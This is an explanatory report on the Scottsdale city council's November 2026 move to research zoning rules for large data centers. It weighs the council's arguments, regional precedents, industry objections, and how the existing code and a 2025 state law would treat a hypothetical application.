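# Scottsdale's November 2026 move toward data center rules

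## What the Scottsdale council decided

In November 2026 the city council of Scottsdale, Arizona, told its city attorney to explore rules for large data centers. A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data for internet services, companies and AI systems. Scottsdale, a city of about 250,000 people on Phoenix's eastern border, has two small ones. No developer had applied to build a large one, and city staff thought it unlikely that any would.

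Ryman (2026), in *Scottsdale eyes data center rules even as big projects stay away*, reported the decision for the local television station ABC15 on November 26. The Phoenix Focal published a detailed account, *Scottsdale Council Moves to Regulate Data Centers* (2026), a day later. It appears to retell Ryman's story, so the quotations from the meeting probably come from one line of reporting, not two. The Phoenix Focal places the discussion at "a recent council meeting" but doesn't give the date, the text of the motion, who moved it or the vote tally. Those details remain unestablished, as does the month of the meeting, since November is when the story appeared. Mayor Lisa Borowsky spoke in favor, and Councilman Adam Kwasman, who had called the discussion grandstanding, supported the motion in the end.

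The city's own record is clearer about an earlier step. The City of Scottsdale's *July 1, 2026 Regular Meeting and Work Study Session Closed Caption Transcript* (2026) shows that Borowsky moved to put a zoning ordinance for data centers on a future agenda, and Councilwoman Solange Whitehead seconded. Borowsky wanted an item that let the council both discuss and act, since that seemed quicker than a separate study session, but she left the format to staff. Nobody else commented. The council then voted, but the transcript, which consists of raw captions the city has not checked, has no tally for that vote either.

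Minutes earlier, the council had dealt with a companion motion by Borowsky on large water users. She first gave the threshold for a large user in acre-feet, then corrected it to 250,000 gallons a year. That is about 685 gallons a day, which two or three ordinary households could use, so the corrected figure is probably another slip or an error in the captions.

Members expected the water item back in August or September but set no date for the data center item. The City of Scottsdale's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) for September 8 has nothing on data centers, and the word "recent" in a late November story suggests that the discussion took place in the fall. If it grew out of the July motion, as seems likely, the matter moved slowly. In July the mayor wanted requirements "on the books as soon as possible", but by late November the council had only asked for research.

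The direction starts that research but adopts no rule and puts no hold on applications. The Phoenix Focal reports that Scottsdale's ordinances do not specifically define or regulate data centers. The city attorney (Luis Santaella, at least as of July) can give advice and draft legislation, but only the council can pass it. Borowsky asked for a look at what is "appropriate and is relied upon by other communities", but there is no report that the council gave the attorney a list of options to compare. The council set no date for returning to the subject.

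Residents may not hear all of the attorney's answer. The City of Scottsdale agenda carries a standing notice that council members may vote to go into a closed executive session to get legal advice on an item. They have to return to open session to adopt anything.

### The existing data centers and the hyperscale kind

A data center's size is usually measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, like the flow of water through a pipe. A facility that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. Averaged over a year, an American home draws a little over a thousandth of a megawatt, so a steady megawatt is enough for roughly 800 homes.

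Scottsdale's two data centers have been near Scottsdale Airport since about 2000. City staff told the council that they operate much like a large office or warehouse and have never caused problems. Kevin Burke, the city's senior director of economic development, said such facilities are between 5 and 15 MW. He said the smallest of the hyperscale (very large) data centers now coming to other communities would be 200 MW.

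The smallest hyperscale facility would draw 13 to 40 times as much power as either of the two existing data centers. Running at 200 MW around the clock, it would use as much electricity as about 160,000 average American homes, which is probably more homes than a city of 250,000 people has. Burke was giving round numbers aloud, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is large enough to limit what Scottsdale can learn from its own experience. If staff are right that the city has had a quarter of a century without trouble, that is good evidence about buildings that draw 5 to 15 MW but poor evidence about one that draws 200 MW.

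It also leaves whoever writes a Scottsdale ordinance to pick a size threshold or regulate data centers of every size. The reports describe the council's target as "large-scale" data centers but give no number, and other places use "hyperscale" for much smaller facilities than Burke had in mind. In Oro Valley, a town north of Tucson, the planning commission backed a ban on data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley panel backs ban on 'hyperscale' data centers, adds tougher reporting* (2026). A 20 MW threshold in Scottsdale would cover nearly everything larger than the city's existing facilities, which fall just below it. If the threshold were 200 MW, a developer could avoid the rule by building at 150 MW, ten times the top of Burke's range for the existing facilities.

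### How an Arizona city controls land use

The July motion was for a zoning ordinance, and zoning is a city's main power over what people build. A zoning code divides the city into districts and sets out how owners may use their land in each.

Some land uses are allowed by right, which means the city has no discretionary vote and must approve any application that meets the code. Oro Valley's staff gave an example in October 2026. The town's code then allowed data centers of any type or size in the commercial and tech park zones. Staff said the town would have been legally bound to approve any application that met the code, which had no limits on data centers' energy use, water use or noise.

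For other uses the owner needs a use permit, which gives permission in a single case, usually with conditions. Scottsdale calls it a conditional use permit, and the council handles them routinely. At the July 1 meeting it considered a request from the Old Town Tavern, a bar that wanted to move into the building next door. The new site already had central business zoning, but the owners still needed one permit for the bar and another for live entertainment. City staff proposed limits on outdoor speakers. Such permits typically stay with the land indefinitely, but the owners agreed to let the permit lapse after three years unless the council renewed it. The planning commission had unanimously recommended approval in January. A month later the council postponed the case, and the owners returned in July with a revised plan that needed fewer parking spaces.

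In September the council had before it a use permit for another bar, of about 1,170 square feet. A bar the size of a small apartment, then, needs the council's individual permission in Scottsdale, while a data center has no entry of its own in the code. (It does not follow that an owner could put one anywhere. Staff would have to decide which existing category a data center belongs in, and the answer would determine where it could go and on what terms.)

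When the district forbids what an owner wants to do, the owner can ask for a rezoning, a council vote that changes which uses that piece of land may have. The council may refuse. In late October 2026, the council in Glendale, a city west of Phoenix, instead approved a rezoning and an annexation, which brings land inside the city limits. This cleared the way for a large data center with its own gas-fired power facility (Williams, 2026, *Glendale City Council approves Project Eagle data center, natural gas power facility*).

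A text amendment changes the wording of the zoning code and applies to all owners across the city, whether or not they have a project in mind. A council can use one to define data centers, confine them to certain districts, require a use permit where owners could previously build by right, or forbid them. If Scottsdale's research leads to a zoning rule, it would most likely be a text amendment.

### From research to a binding ordinance

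Several steps lie between an attorney's research and a rule that binds a landowner:

1. The attorney reports back. If the council wants a rule, it starts an amendment, and staff and the attorney draft the text.
2. The city publishes notice of a public hearing.
3. The planning commission holds the hearing and sends the council a recommendation.
4. The council holds its own hearing and votes. On Scottsdale's seven-member council, four votes make a majority.
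5. Opponents have 30 days under state law to collect signatures for a referendum, a popular vote on a measure that the council has already passed.

The commission's recommendation does not bind the council. Oro Valley's commission voted 4-1 on October 27, 2026 to ban the largest data centers and end by-right approval for the rest. The next evening, in a ten-minute special session, the town council set that permit approach aside and voted 7-0 to remove standalone data centers from every zoning district, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley bans standalone data centers, sets aside permit approach for now* (2026).

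A day between commission and council is unusually fast. Phoenix's data center amendment was on the council's agenda for a public hearing on June 18, 2025, but the council postponed it until July. The city's July agenda paired it with a data center amendment to the general plan, which sets long-range land use policy. Tucson needed about a year. Its council told staff to update the zoning requirements in the summer of 2025, when it refused to annex the site of a proposed data center called Project Blue, and approved rules in August 2026, as reported in AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council approves regulations on large scale data centers* (2026). Tucson was under pressure from a specific project and an angry public. Scottsdale has no application pending, so it may also need about a year, or longer.

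Scottsdale residents petitioned for a referendum on a rezoning for Axon, the company that makes Taser weapons. According to a machine-written meeting summary on Citizen Portal, the council declined to call a special election for March 2026, which left November 2026 as the next available date. A petition can evidently keep a land use decision in doubt for many months after the council has voted. The same would apply to a data center rule, whether developers or landowners disliked it or residents thought it too weak.

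### The building boom around Phoenix

Scottsdale's council took up data centers while neighboring cities were dealing with actual projects. Blasius (2026), in *Why Arizona is now a hotspot for data center construction*, describes a construction boom across the Phoenix area, on vacant lots and former farmland. Christiansen (2026), in *Glendale approves 160-acre data center annexation amid neighbor concerns*, reported that Glendale's council approved annexing 160 acres, a quarter of a square mile, for two developments named Project Eagle and Project Baccara, despite residents' worries about pollution.

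Other governments in the area have been revisiting their rules. Leaders in Peoria, next to Glendale, agreed in September 2026 to update data center zoning that was about 20 years old, according to Santa Cruz (2026), in *Metro Phoenix city to tighten data center rules after 20 years*. Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego has been trying to support investment in technology while protecting residents, according to Harder (2026), in *Phoenix mayor walks fine line on AI boom*. Burke considers Scottsdale somewhat different because it lacks the sites that other communities in the region can offer.

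## The case for acting now and the case for leaving it alone

No report mentions anyone at the November meeting disputing Burke's view of the sites, but members disagreed about what to do. Some wanted protection against a project that may never come, while Kwasman wanted to end the discussion.

### The mayor, Whitehead and a worried neighbor

Borowsky's argument is mainly about timing. In November she said the city needs to be ready if an application arrives. In July, according to the City of Scottsdale transcript, she had told the council that it "could see one coming" and that she wouldn't want the rules to come forward at the same time as an application. She asked then for fairly narrow requirements rather than a ban: significant noise abatement and a closed cooling system, in which a data center supplies its own water and recycles it.

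The city's dealings with Axon probably shaped this view. Minutes earlier, while proposing the ordinance on large water users, Borowsky recalled that water had been a potential issue with Axon's project. She said the city attorney had advised her that Scottsdale could not require the company to bring its own water and might be sued if it tried. She added that Phoenix and many other cities have ordinances for large water users. She didn't explain the connection, but her reasoning seems to be that a city can't easily impose a requirement on one applicant when its code contains no such rule, whereas a general rule already in force would apply to every applicant. Her account of the attorney's advice was brief and secondhand, so it doesn't establish how much protection a general rule would give.

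At the November meeting, Whitehead listed "the noise, the water usage and the energy demands" as the three concerns, according to The Phoenix Focal, whose account includes no figures from her for any of them. She doesn't appear to oppose development in general. In July, while supporting the Old Town Tavern's permits, she told the council that government's job is to enable a business to succeed. *Developer May Be Eyeing Data Center in Scottsdale* (Graber, 2026) reports that when a developer approached her about a possible data center, she returned its executives' campaign donations and said she would evaluate the project fairly.

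Phoenix planners gave another reason for rules during that city's 2025 debate. They wrote that data centers create few jobs, take up land that could go to employers or housing, and leave "inactive" stretches of street, according to Axios' *Phoenix City Council to consider zoning policy for data centers* (2025). The land argument may apply even more strongly in Scottsdale. If the city has few large sites left, a data center on one of them would displace something the city might want more. Burke's remark about sites therefore gives some support to the case for rules, even though it also suggests that a project is less likely.

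Phoenix had much the same gap in its code. When its council approved new rules, the city explained that data centers had historically been similar in scope and size to an office or a telecommunications facility. Scottsdale staff describe their two existing data centers in nearly the same way. On this view, a zoning code doesn't mention data centers because they were small when it was written, and nobody ever decided that the general rules were adequate for large ones.

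Malcolm Sebal, the only resident interviewed in the coverage, told a reporter that neighbors felt "some trepidation" about what might replace an elementary school that closes at the end of the school year. He did not want an AI data center there. No proposal for one has been reported, and one interview is not enough to judge opinion across the city.

What the council asked for also might not address Sebal's fear. If the rule covers only "large-scale" data centers, it might miss the kind that could fit on his street. Elementary schools usually occupy about 10 to 15 acres, whereas Glendale annexed 160 acres for its two data center developments. A school site would more plausibly hold a building like the ones near the airport. To reassure him, a rule would have to address smaller facilities too, or how close any data center may come to houses.

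### The attorney general and Local Progress

Kris Mayes, Arizona's elected attorney general, has gone much further than anyone on the Scottsdale council. On September 1, 2026, she called for a statewide pause on new data centers, citing a shrinking water supply and soaring energy costs (Williams, 2026, *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers*). Her call did not itself stop new projects, and Glendale's council approved Project Eagle about eight weeks later.

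Mayes has also pressed for binding terms on individual projects. At a crowded town hall in early December, she asked SpaceX for legally enforceable commitments about an AI campus it has proposed in the Willcox area of southeastern Arizona (Krasean, 2026, *AG Kris Mayes demands written promises from SpaceX over Willcox data*). That is closer to what Borowsky wants, since both officials prefer written obligations to relying on a developer's goodwill.

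Mayes's two reasons concern resources that cities share. A data center in Glendale can add to the demand on supplies that people in Scottsdale also use, so Scottsdale residents have a stake in projects outside their city. A Scottsdale ordinance can keep a data center out of the city, but if the same one is built 20 miles away, much of the regional demand for power remains. Her argument therefore supports state action more directly than it supports a rule in one city.

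In July 2026, Local Progress, a network of progressive local elected officials, published *No Buildout for Billionaires*, a guide intended partly for places that "do not yet have a data center but need guardrails". Its argument also applies to Scottsdale, which has two data centers but none of the size the guide covers. According to the guide, developers depend on speed and secrecy. They use non-disclosure agreements to avoid scrutiny and quietly seek approvals for several sites at once, knowing that some will fail. If one locality slows them down, they move to the next, and they favor places that scrutinize them least. A city that waits for a public application may therefore learn of a project only after the developer has done most of its planning.

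In the Phoenix area, this means each city that tightens its rules makes the remaining ones more attractive to developers. Phoenix has already acted and Peoria has agreed to. Scottsdale's code has nothing about data centers, so the city could become more attractive to them without changing anything. But a developer can only move to a place with land and electricity. If Burke is right about the sites, lenient rules won't bring a 200 MW facility to Scottsdale, though they might attract something smaller.

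The guide is an advocacy document. It describes the building boom as a corporate power grab and gives little space to anything a city might gain. Its account of developers' tactics is general, with no evidence about Scottsdale. Some of its advice is useful regardless of the politics. It sets the hyperscale threshold at 100 MW, half of Burke's figure, and recommends that localities define these facilities by their actual use of energy and other resources, because measures such as floor area and the number of servers go out of date quickly. Local Progress adapted the guide from *Local Interventions*, a toolkit by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. *Local Interventions* is more cautious than the guide in warning that state law, existing regulation and political conditions will make some measures unworkable in some places.

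### Kwasman's objection

Kwasman asked his colleagues to admit that data centers were "not an issue in Scottsdale" and to close the matter. He said continuing with it was grandstanding. The coverage gives no other reason from him and does not explain why he then supported the motion.

The facts available to Kwasman could support a fuller argument against acting now. Nobody had applied, Burke thought a large project unlikely, and the existing data centers had caused no trouble. A council has limited time, and rules written before there is a project may not suit the one that is eventually proposed. Kwasman did not make this case in any reported remark, but he raised a similar concern in July, when he asked the council to schedule its discussion of water after a pending federal ruling so that members would not have to meet again.

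His vote is compatible with his complaint, since a member can think a subject is mostly for show and still see no harm in asking a lawyer to look into it. He may also have wanted to avoid being the only member to oppose a popular cause. On the charge of grandstanding, Whitehead at least had no election coming, because she had won another term outright in the July primary. That doesn't settle anyone's motives, and the charge has no bearing on whether the city needs rules.

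### What the industry argued in Phoenix

No developer or industry lawyer appears in the coverage of Scottsdale's November discussion. The debate in Phoenix is the best guide to what they would argue. The most prominent critic there was Rose Law Group, an Arizona law firm that represents data center developers and the companies that use the buildings.

Jordan Rose, the founder of Rose Law Group, warned in December 2024, when Phoenix officials were beginning to seek tighter rules, that changing where data centers could go might severely harm the state's ability to meet the economy's technological needs (Maryniak, 2024, *Jordan Rose, founder and president of Rose Law Group, says Phoenix’s efforts*). Rose went further once there was a draft ordinance. In a comment that the firm published alongside an excerpt from Duda's *Proposed zoning policy for Phoenix data centers needs ‘crucial tweaks’*,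 Rose predicted that the ordinance would "regulate new data centers out of existence" in the city and damage its reputation as friendly to technology. Rose thought the ordinance's main fault was the timing of "will serve" commitments, in which a utility agrees to supply a project with power.

An unclear rule could have disrupted work that companies had paid for in good faith. Murphy, writing for the construction publication AZBEX, counted eight Phoenix data center projects in design, planning or construction, with an estimated construction value of more than $4 billion. Developers had already delivered four more, worth $2 billion.

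The other complaint was that Phoenix moved too fast. The city told its planners in December 2024 to start drafting, and they produced a text in late April 2025 for a council vote less than two months later. Murphy notes that major changes to land use rules commonly need over a year of consultation before the council has a finished text to vote on. In Phoenix, the meetings with developers and other interested parties came only after planners had written the draft. *Phoenix Planning Committee Villages Oppose Rush to Data Center Killing Ordinance*, published on the firm's own news site, Rose Law Group Reporter, contrasted Phoenix's schedule with the 20 to 24 months that the suburbs of Chandler and Surprise had spent on their drafts.

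The firm had support from outside the industry. Phoenix consults village planning committees, groups of residents who advise on development in their parts of the city. By the firm's count, 14 committees voted. Four approved the ordinance as it stood, and nine recommended it but asked for another 60 to 90 days to redraft it. The nine's reasons included vague language and the need to protect investment in existing projects. ABC15's *Phoenix modifies proposed data center regulations, postpones discussion until July* mentions concerns from only five committees, so it is unclear how widespread they were. Even by the firm's count, the nine supported having an ordinance. Phoenix modified its proposal, put off the vote by two weeks, and then approved the new rules.

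Rose's prediction that new data centers would disappear from Phoenix is hard to test so soon. Construction across the wider area continued to boom in 2026, but many of those projects started before the rules changed or are outside the city. The firm also has an interest in delay, because longer drafting can give its clients more time to apply under the old rules.

The complaint about haste is stronger, but Scottsdale can easily meet it because the city has no pending application and no reported deadline. If a sound ordinance takes 20 to 24 months, as the industry says, that is a reason to start early. At that pace, a process begun in November 2026 would finish between July and November 2028. If the council waited for an application, it would have to choose between the rushed drafting that Rose criticized and having no special rules.

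The argument that rules deter investment is weaker in Scottsdale than it was in Phoenix. Scottsdale has no reported pipeline of projects for a rule to disrupt. If no large data center is likely to come, a rule against large ones would turn away very little money, though it would also have less benefit.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People in this debate can seem to disagree more than they do, because "not an issue" may mean that a large project is unlikely, that the city needs no rules, or both. A third claim, that preparing rules costs little, often goes unspoken. The speakers' positions, as far as their public remarks show them, are these:

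| Speaker | A large project is unlikely | Rules are unnecessary | Preparing rules costs little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Burke | Agrees, for lack of sites | No reported view | No reported view |
| Adam Kwasman | Seems to agree | Seems to agree, but backed the research | No reported view |
| Lisa Borowsky | Treats one as possible | Disagrees | Seems to assume it |
| Solange Whitehead | Has heard from a developer | Disagrees | No reported view |
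| Local Progress | No view on Scottsdale | Disagrees, even for places with no data center | No stated view |
| Jordan Rose | No view on Scottsdale | Asked Phoenix for changes to its draft | Disagrees if a city hurries |

Kwasman's claim does not follow from Burke's. Homeowners insure against fires they don't expect, and whether that makes sense depends on the size of the loss and the price of the policy. Scottsdale can similarly weigh the possible harm against the burden of acting. Research takes staff hours and a place on the council's agenda, which City Manager Greg Caton warned in July would probably be very full after the summer break. Adopting a rule could be a greater burden, because it affects what owners may do with their land. The November motion committed the city only to the research, which may be why Kwasman could vote for it.

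The remaining disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. **Could a large project come to Scottsdale?** Burke points to the shortage of sites. Borowsky thinks the possibility is real enough to prepare for.
2. **Would the present rules cope if one did?** The code has no specific provisions for data centers, but its general limits might still stop a bad project or improve it.
3. **Which harms can a city control?** Whitehead's list puts noise, which neighbors hear, beside water and energy, which Mayes treats as problems for the whole state.
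4. **Does acting early lower the legal risk?** Borowsky wants rules in place before anyone applies. But a rule can bring a lawsuit of its own: in Marana, a town near Tucson, a landowner has sued for $350 million over data center regulations, according to Cree (2026), in *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception*.

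## Could a large data center be built in Scottsdale?

Kevin Burke called a large project unlikely because Scottsdale lacks the "site availability" of other communities in the region. That comparison could be true even if the city had one or two suitable sites. It also doesn't cover what would happen under the zoning code if a developer found one.

### How Scottsdale compares on land

The two existing data centers are around Scottsdale Airport, where the plots are tiny compared with sites in Glendale and Buckeye. The data center company QTS bought 400 acres in Glendale for $255 million in 2022, and Buckeye, on the western edge of the metropolitan area, is planning a technology corridor on 2,106 acres, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *Center of Debate* (2026). The largest undeveloped site in the airport's business district was about 9 acres, according to *Scottsdale Airpark Aviation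 Site*, an undated broker's listing.

Larger sites come up for sale elsewhere in the city. AZBEX reported that Mack Real Estate Group paid $125 million, more than twice the opening bid, for 124 acres at Loop 101 and Bell Road in north Scottsdale at a 2022 state land auction. The potential uses included homes, logistics and flexible industrial space, but not a data center.

Mack's price works out to about $1 million an acre, which is expensive for industrial land, but data center companies can afford it. Vantage Data Centers paid more than $58 million for 70 acres in Glendale in December 2025, or about $830,000 an acre. High prices probably push data center companies toward the western suburbs without ruling Scottsdale out. Baker Development, one of the firms that bid against Mack, has since given the city the only reported sign of interest in a data center.

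### Baker Development and the General Dynamics site

Graber reported in the Daily Independent in September 2026 that the developer who approached Councilwoman Solange Whitehead was from Baker, a Chicago firm with its headquarters in Scottsdale. Whitehead said someone from the firm raised the idea at an event and that she ended the conversation before they discussed any details. She returned donations of $1,000 from Warren Baker, the chief executive, and $2,500 from Daniel Slack, the president.

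Whitehead also told the newspaper that the firm has "a big data center proposed for Scottsdale", but the rest of the story doesn't support anything so definite. Nobody had filed an application, and she can't have learned much about size or location from a conversation that stopped before the details. She may have heard more elsewhere, or she may have used "proposed" loosely. Baker and Slack did not respond to repeated requests for comment, and no reply or application had been reported by late November. The Phoenix Focal's account of the council's discussion doesn't mention the firm.

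Baker's website lists a 47-acre site with industrial zoning at 8201 E. McDowell Road. County records show that General Dynamics, a defense contractor, still owns it, and Baker advertises it for a headquarters, manufacturing, logistics or warehouses. The zoning makes the site an obvious candidate for a data center, but the story does not establish that Baker had it in mind, so it is better treated as a possible location than as a known plan.

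Baker's record makes the idea more credible. In 2021 the firm bought 28.4 acres of a former Motorola semiconductor plant in Phoenix, about four miles west of the General Dynamics site. It planned to build either 800,000 square feet of data center space or an industrial project half that size, according to AZ Big Media's *Baker buys site in Phoenix*. Spiess reported in *Baker Completes First Phase at 72-Acre Redevelopment of Former Motorola Manufacturing Facility* that Baker had delivered one of four parcels there to a data center user. Slack said the site's "substation-level power" was attracting other well-known companies.

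The Motorola land was not vacant when Baker took it on, and neither is the General Dynamics land. GBIG's *8201 E McDowell Rd*, an entry in a database of green buildings, describes a 1.5 million-square-foot office and laboratory building at the address. Clearing it would add cost and time, but Baker has done that kind of work before. Counting Scottsdale's empty plots therefore misses some of the places where a data center could go. (Oro Valley's staff, who didn't expect a hyperscale application either, drew attention to redevelopment sites as well as vacant land.)

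### How large a data center 47 acres could hold

Neither Baker nor the city has published a capacity for the General Dynamics site, so the figures below are rough estimates based on other campuses in the Phoenix area.

Aligned Data Centers is building a 100-acre campus in Glendale with four planned facilities, one of them 72 MW, according to the City of Glendale's *Aligned Data Centers Breaks Ground In Glendale* (2025). If all four were that size, the campus would draw 288 MW, or about 2.9 MW an acre. At that density, 47 acres would hold about 135 MW. That is well below Burke's 200 MW threshold for a hyperscale data center, but nine times the 15 MW at the top of his range for Scottsdale's existing facilities.

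Three of the four buildings in that estimate are guesses, so a second estimate based on floor space is a useful check. EdgeCore's campus in Mesa will have 450 MW in 3.1 million square feet, or about 145 MW per million square feet, according to AZ Big Media's *EdgeCore celebrates topping off of second data center building*. In I-1, Scottsdale's main industrial zoning district, an owner may build floor space equal to 80% of the lot. On 47 acres that is about 1.64 million square feet, enough for 238 MW at EdgeCore's density.

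An owner might build less than the limit allows. Baker's 2021 plan for Phoenix had a slightly lower ratio of floor space to land, which would give about 190 MW on the General Dynamics site. But EdgeCore's figure covers only computing equipment, so total demand, including cooling, would be higher.

The same methods give these results for the three Scottsdale sites:

| Site | Acres | At Aligned's power per acre | At EdgeCore's density and the I-1 floor limit |
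|---|---|---|---|
| Airpark listing | 9 | 26 MW | 45 MW |
| General Dynamics | 47 | 135 MW | 238 MW |
| Loop 101 and Bell Road | 124 | 357 MW | 627 MW |

The last column assumes that every site is zoned I-1, but only the airpark listing confirms this. The table also doesn't account for the owners' plans for their land. Still, it suggests that a 200 MW data center needs between 40 and 70 acres, less than the hundreds of acres that the largest campuses occupy. Even the 9-acre site could hold a building larger than either of the existing ones.

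These estimates could be too high, because a data center also needs a substation, backup generators and cooling equipment, which may take up a larger share of a small site. General Dynamics might also sell only part of its land. But the estimates could be too low, because data centers are getting denser. In Eloy, a small city between Phoenix and Tucson, a company planned 400 MW in about 855,000 square feet, according to Murphy, which is more than three times EdgeCore's density. Nick Wood, a Phoenix zoning attorney, told the Phoenix Business Journal that developers are fitting more into smaller spaces. If that continues, the shortage of land will do less each year to keep large data centers out of Scottsdale.

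### Whether the power would be there

A site large enough for a 135 MW data center would also need a utility that can deliver that much power. Aligned's Glendale campus needs a new 230-kilovolt transmission line, which Arizona Public Service, the local utility, will provide. A project in Scottsdale would also have to compete with many others for power. The Phoenix area had about 5,000 MW of data center projects under construction or in planning in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2020, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC and city leaders take action to manage data center growth* (2025).

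Jay Kramer, a real estate attorney, told the Phoenix Business Journal that power availability in Arizona varies widely by place and time. He said land with a confirmed supply often sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars an acre more than ordinary industrial land. Nobody has reported how much power the General Dynamics site could get. A building of that size presumably has a large grid connection already, but offices and laboratories use far less power per square foot than data centers. A 135 MW project would almost certainly need new lines and a new substation.

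Power supply is therefore a better reason than land to doubt that a very large project will come soon, though it might not stop a company from applying. Phoenix's 2025 ordinance addressed utilities' commitments to supply a project, but Scottsdale's land use table includes no such condition for data processing.

Burke's forecast looks sound for a campus of several hundred megawatts and reasonable for one of 200 MW. It is of little use for judging a project of 30 to 150 MW. Several sites might accommodate a project of that size, which would still be far outside the city's experience. Whether the council could refuse it depends mostly on how the land is zoned.

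### What the zoning code already allows

The Phoenix Focal states that Scottsdale's ordinances do not specifically define or regulate data centers. It is right that the term is undefined. Zoneomics' *Definitions*, a copy of the code's glossary, has no entry for it between "curb elevation" and "day care". But the code's main land use table has a row for "data processing, hosting and related service", and staff would very probably put a data center there. The phrase closely follows a heading in the federal industry classification that covers companies providing computers and infrastructure for hosting and processing data.

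The table allows this use by right, without a use permit, in two districts, I-1 (Industrial Park) and I-G (Light Employment). No footnote limits its size. By contrast, an elementary school in either district needs a use permit from the council, as does a heliport in I-1 that is away from the airport.

The table appears in *Proposed Text Amendment to Scottsdale Zoning Ordinance Table 11.201A Use Permissions* (2024), an application that the Phoenix law firm Bergin, Frakes, Smalley & Oberholtzer sent to the city in December 2024. The firm wanted permission to turn vacant offices into indoor storage, and its copy of the code dates from October 2023. The City of Scottsdale's *Land Use Tables*, which includes amendments through November 2024, has newer footnotes about housing but none about data processing. The council could have changed the row since then, though nothing in the November 2026 discussion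 suggests that it did.

The gap in Scottsdale's code is that it lists a use close enough to a data center to give an owner permission to build one without a vote. If the table had no suitable row, the owner would be worse off, because the code allows buildings "only for uses noted". Murphy reported that Eloy's code did not list data centers as a permitted use, so the developer there asked for a planned area development, a zoning type in which the council approves a project's own plan and standards.

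City staff could argue that the row describes office-like businesses and that a 135 MW facility is a different kind of use. The stated purpose of I-1, to "sustain and enhance major employment opportunities", would help them a little because data centers create few jobs. The code also defines an "analogous use" as one that resembles the permitted uses and is no more harmful than they are. But an owner would have the easier argument. The words of the row fit a data center of any size, and if the city treated its two existing facilities as data processing, it would be hard to explain why a third, larger one was not.

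### The limits that would still apply

By-right permission doesn't exempt an owner from the rules on the size and position of buildings. The City of Scottsdale's *District Regulations* sets these for the two districts:

| Rule | I-1 | I-G |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum floor space | 80% of the lot area | 60% of the lot area |
| Maximum height | 52 feet, or 36 feet within 300 feet of a residential district | 30 feet, including mechanical equipment |
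| Side and rear distance from a single-family district | 30 feet | 50 feet |
| Open space | 10% of the lot, rising to 22% for a 52-foot building | 24% of the lot |
| Share of the lot that buildings may cover | No separate limit | 50% |

Graber describes the General Dynamics site only as industrial, and its capacity would depend heavily on which industrial district it is in. In I-G, buildings could cover at most half the land, and the 30-foot height limit, which includes rooftop cooling equipment, would probably restrict them to a single story. That would allow about 1 million square feet, or roughly 150 MW at EdgeCore's density, compared with 238 MW in I-1. Under either district's rules, a project on 47 acres could still be larger than the ones near the airport.

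In both districts, mechanical equipment must be inside a building or behind a solid wall at least six feet high, unless the city's Development Review Board approves something else. Outdoor activities must be at least 50 feet from a residential district. The zoning standards for these districts mostly control what neighbors can see. They set no decibel limit, even for a site with hundreds of cooling fans, and no cap on electricity or water use. The city's general noise ordinance would still apply, as it does to other businesses.

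### The 2025 law on administrative approval

A project that needs no council vote could still have had a public hearing on its site plan or design, but Arizona has removed much of that opportunity. State law used to let cities choose whether to authorize staff to approve site plans without a public hearing. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2447* (2025), in force since the end of 2025, requires cities to pass an ordinance giving staff that authority.

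The law treats design review the same way when it rests on objective standards. It defines "objective" as free of a city employee's personal interpretation, taste or feelings, and verifiable against a standard the applicant can look up. Every municipality must adopt objective, quantifiable standards, according to Real Estate Daily News' *Arizona's HB 2447* (2025), which draws on an article by land use attorney Benjamin Tate. A 52-foot height limit easily meets that definition. The "sensitive design principles" mentioned in the purpose of I-1 would be harder to defend.

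It is unclear whether Scottsdale has passed its ordinance. The available copy of its district rules still sends some questions to the Development Review Board, but that copy predates the law's effective date. If the city has complied, or does so before anyone applies, it could approve a data center on industrial land without a public hearing. The law covers site plans, development plans, design reviews and various divisions of land, but not rezonings or use permits, so the council still votes on any project that needs either one.

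Before 2026, a city could allow a use by right and still expect some public discussion of the building. Under the new law, a city that wants a hearing on a data center must require one in its zoning code. This gives the council a reason, unrelated to hyperscale projects, to consider use permits.

### A hypothetical application on industrial land

Suppose a company buys a 47-acre site in I-1 and applies to build a 135 MW data center, with buildings no taller than 52 feet and enough open space. Under the present code, the application would go roughly like this:

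1. Staff decide what the use is. If they accept it as data processing and hosting, the company needs neither a rezoning nor a use permit.
2. Staff compare the site plan with the rules on floor space, height, setbacks and screening. A model ordinance from the League of Arizona Cities and Towns has them check subdivision, engineering and flood control rules as well.
3. Staff review the design against the city's objective standards.
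4. Anyone entitled to appeal can challenge the approval. The Town of Oro Valley takes the view that such appeals go to the board of adjustment, a body that reviews decisions by a city's zoning administrator. Scottsdale could well do the same.
5. The company gets its building permits and arranges its power supply.

The council never votes on the plan, though its members could object in public and ask staff to examine it closely. An appeal wouldn't help opponents much, since it would be limited to whether staff had applied the rules correctly. Neighbors would have no official opportunity to argue that Scottsdale should not have a 135 MW data center at all.

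The council would get a say if the company needed something the code does not already allow. For example, a plan that closed a public street could require an abandonment, and one that could not fit within I-1 might need a rezoning. The most likely reason for such a request might be electricity. If the grid could not supply the site, the company might want its own gas-fired plant, as Glendale's Project Eagle will have. Scottsdale's land use table does not list private power plants, so the company would have to show that the plant was an accessory use, which the code defines as an activity "customarily incidental" and "clearly subordinate" to the main one. Staff could reasonably doubt that a plant of more than 100 MW qualifies.

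Otherwise, the council's main option would be to change the code through a text amendment, for example by adding a use permit requirement or a size limit. Whether the new rule could cover a company that had already applied would depend on vested rights, the law on when an owner may rely on the old rules. Borowsky wants requirements ready before an application arrives, which makes the most sense for this kind of site.

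### A hypothetical application on a closed school site

Malcolm Sebal is worried about the elementary school near his home, which is a very different case. He said neighbors were wondering what "they're going to lease it out for", which suggests that the owner would keep the land and find a tenant. A lease would not change what the zoning allows.

The reports do not give the school's zoning. If the school is in a single-family residential district, as many neighborhood schools are, staff would have to reject an application for a data center there, however small or quiet. The use table for Scottsdale's single-family districts includes houses, schools, places of worship and, with a use permit, farms and golf courses, but it has no row for data processing.

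The applicant would need a rezoning to I-1 or I-G, and probably also an amendment to the city's general plan. The planning commission and the council would both hold public hearings. The council could refuse the rezoning on the grounds that industrial buildings do not belong among houses, even if the project met every height and noise rule. It could also approve the rezoning with conditions.

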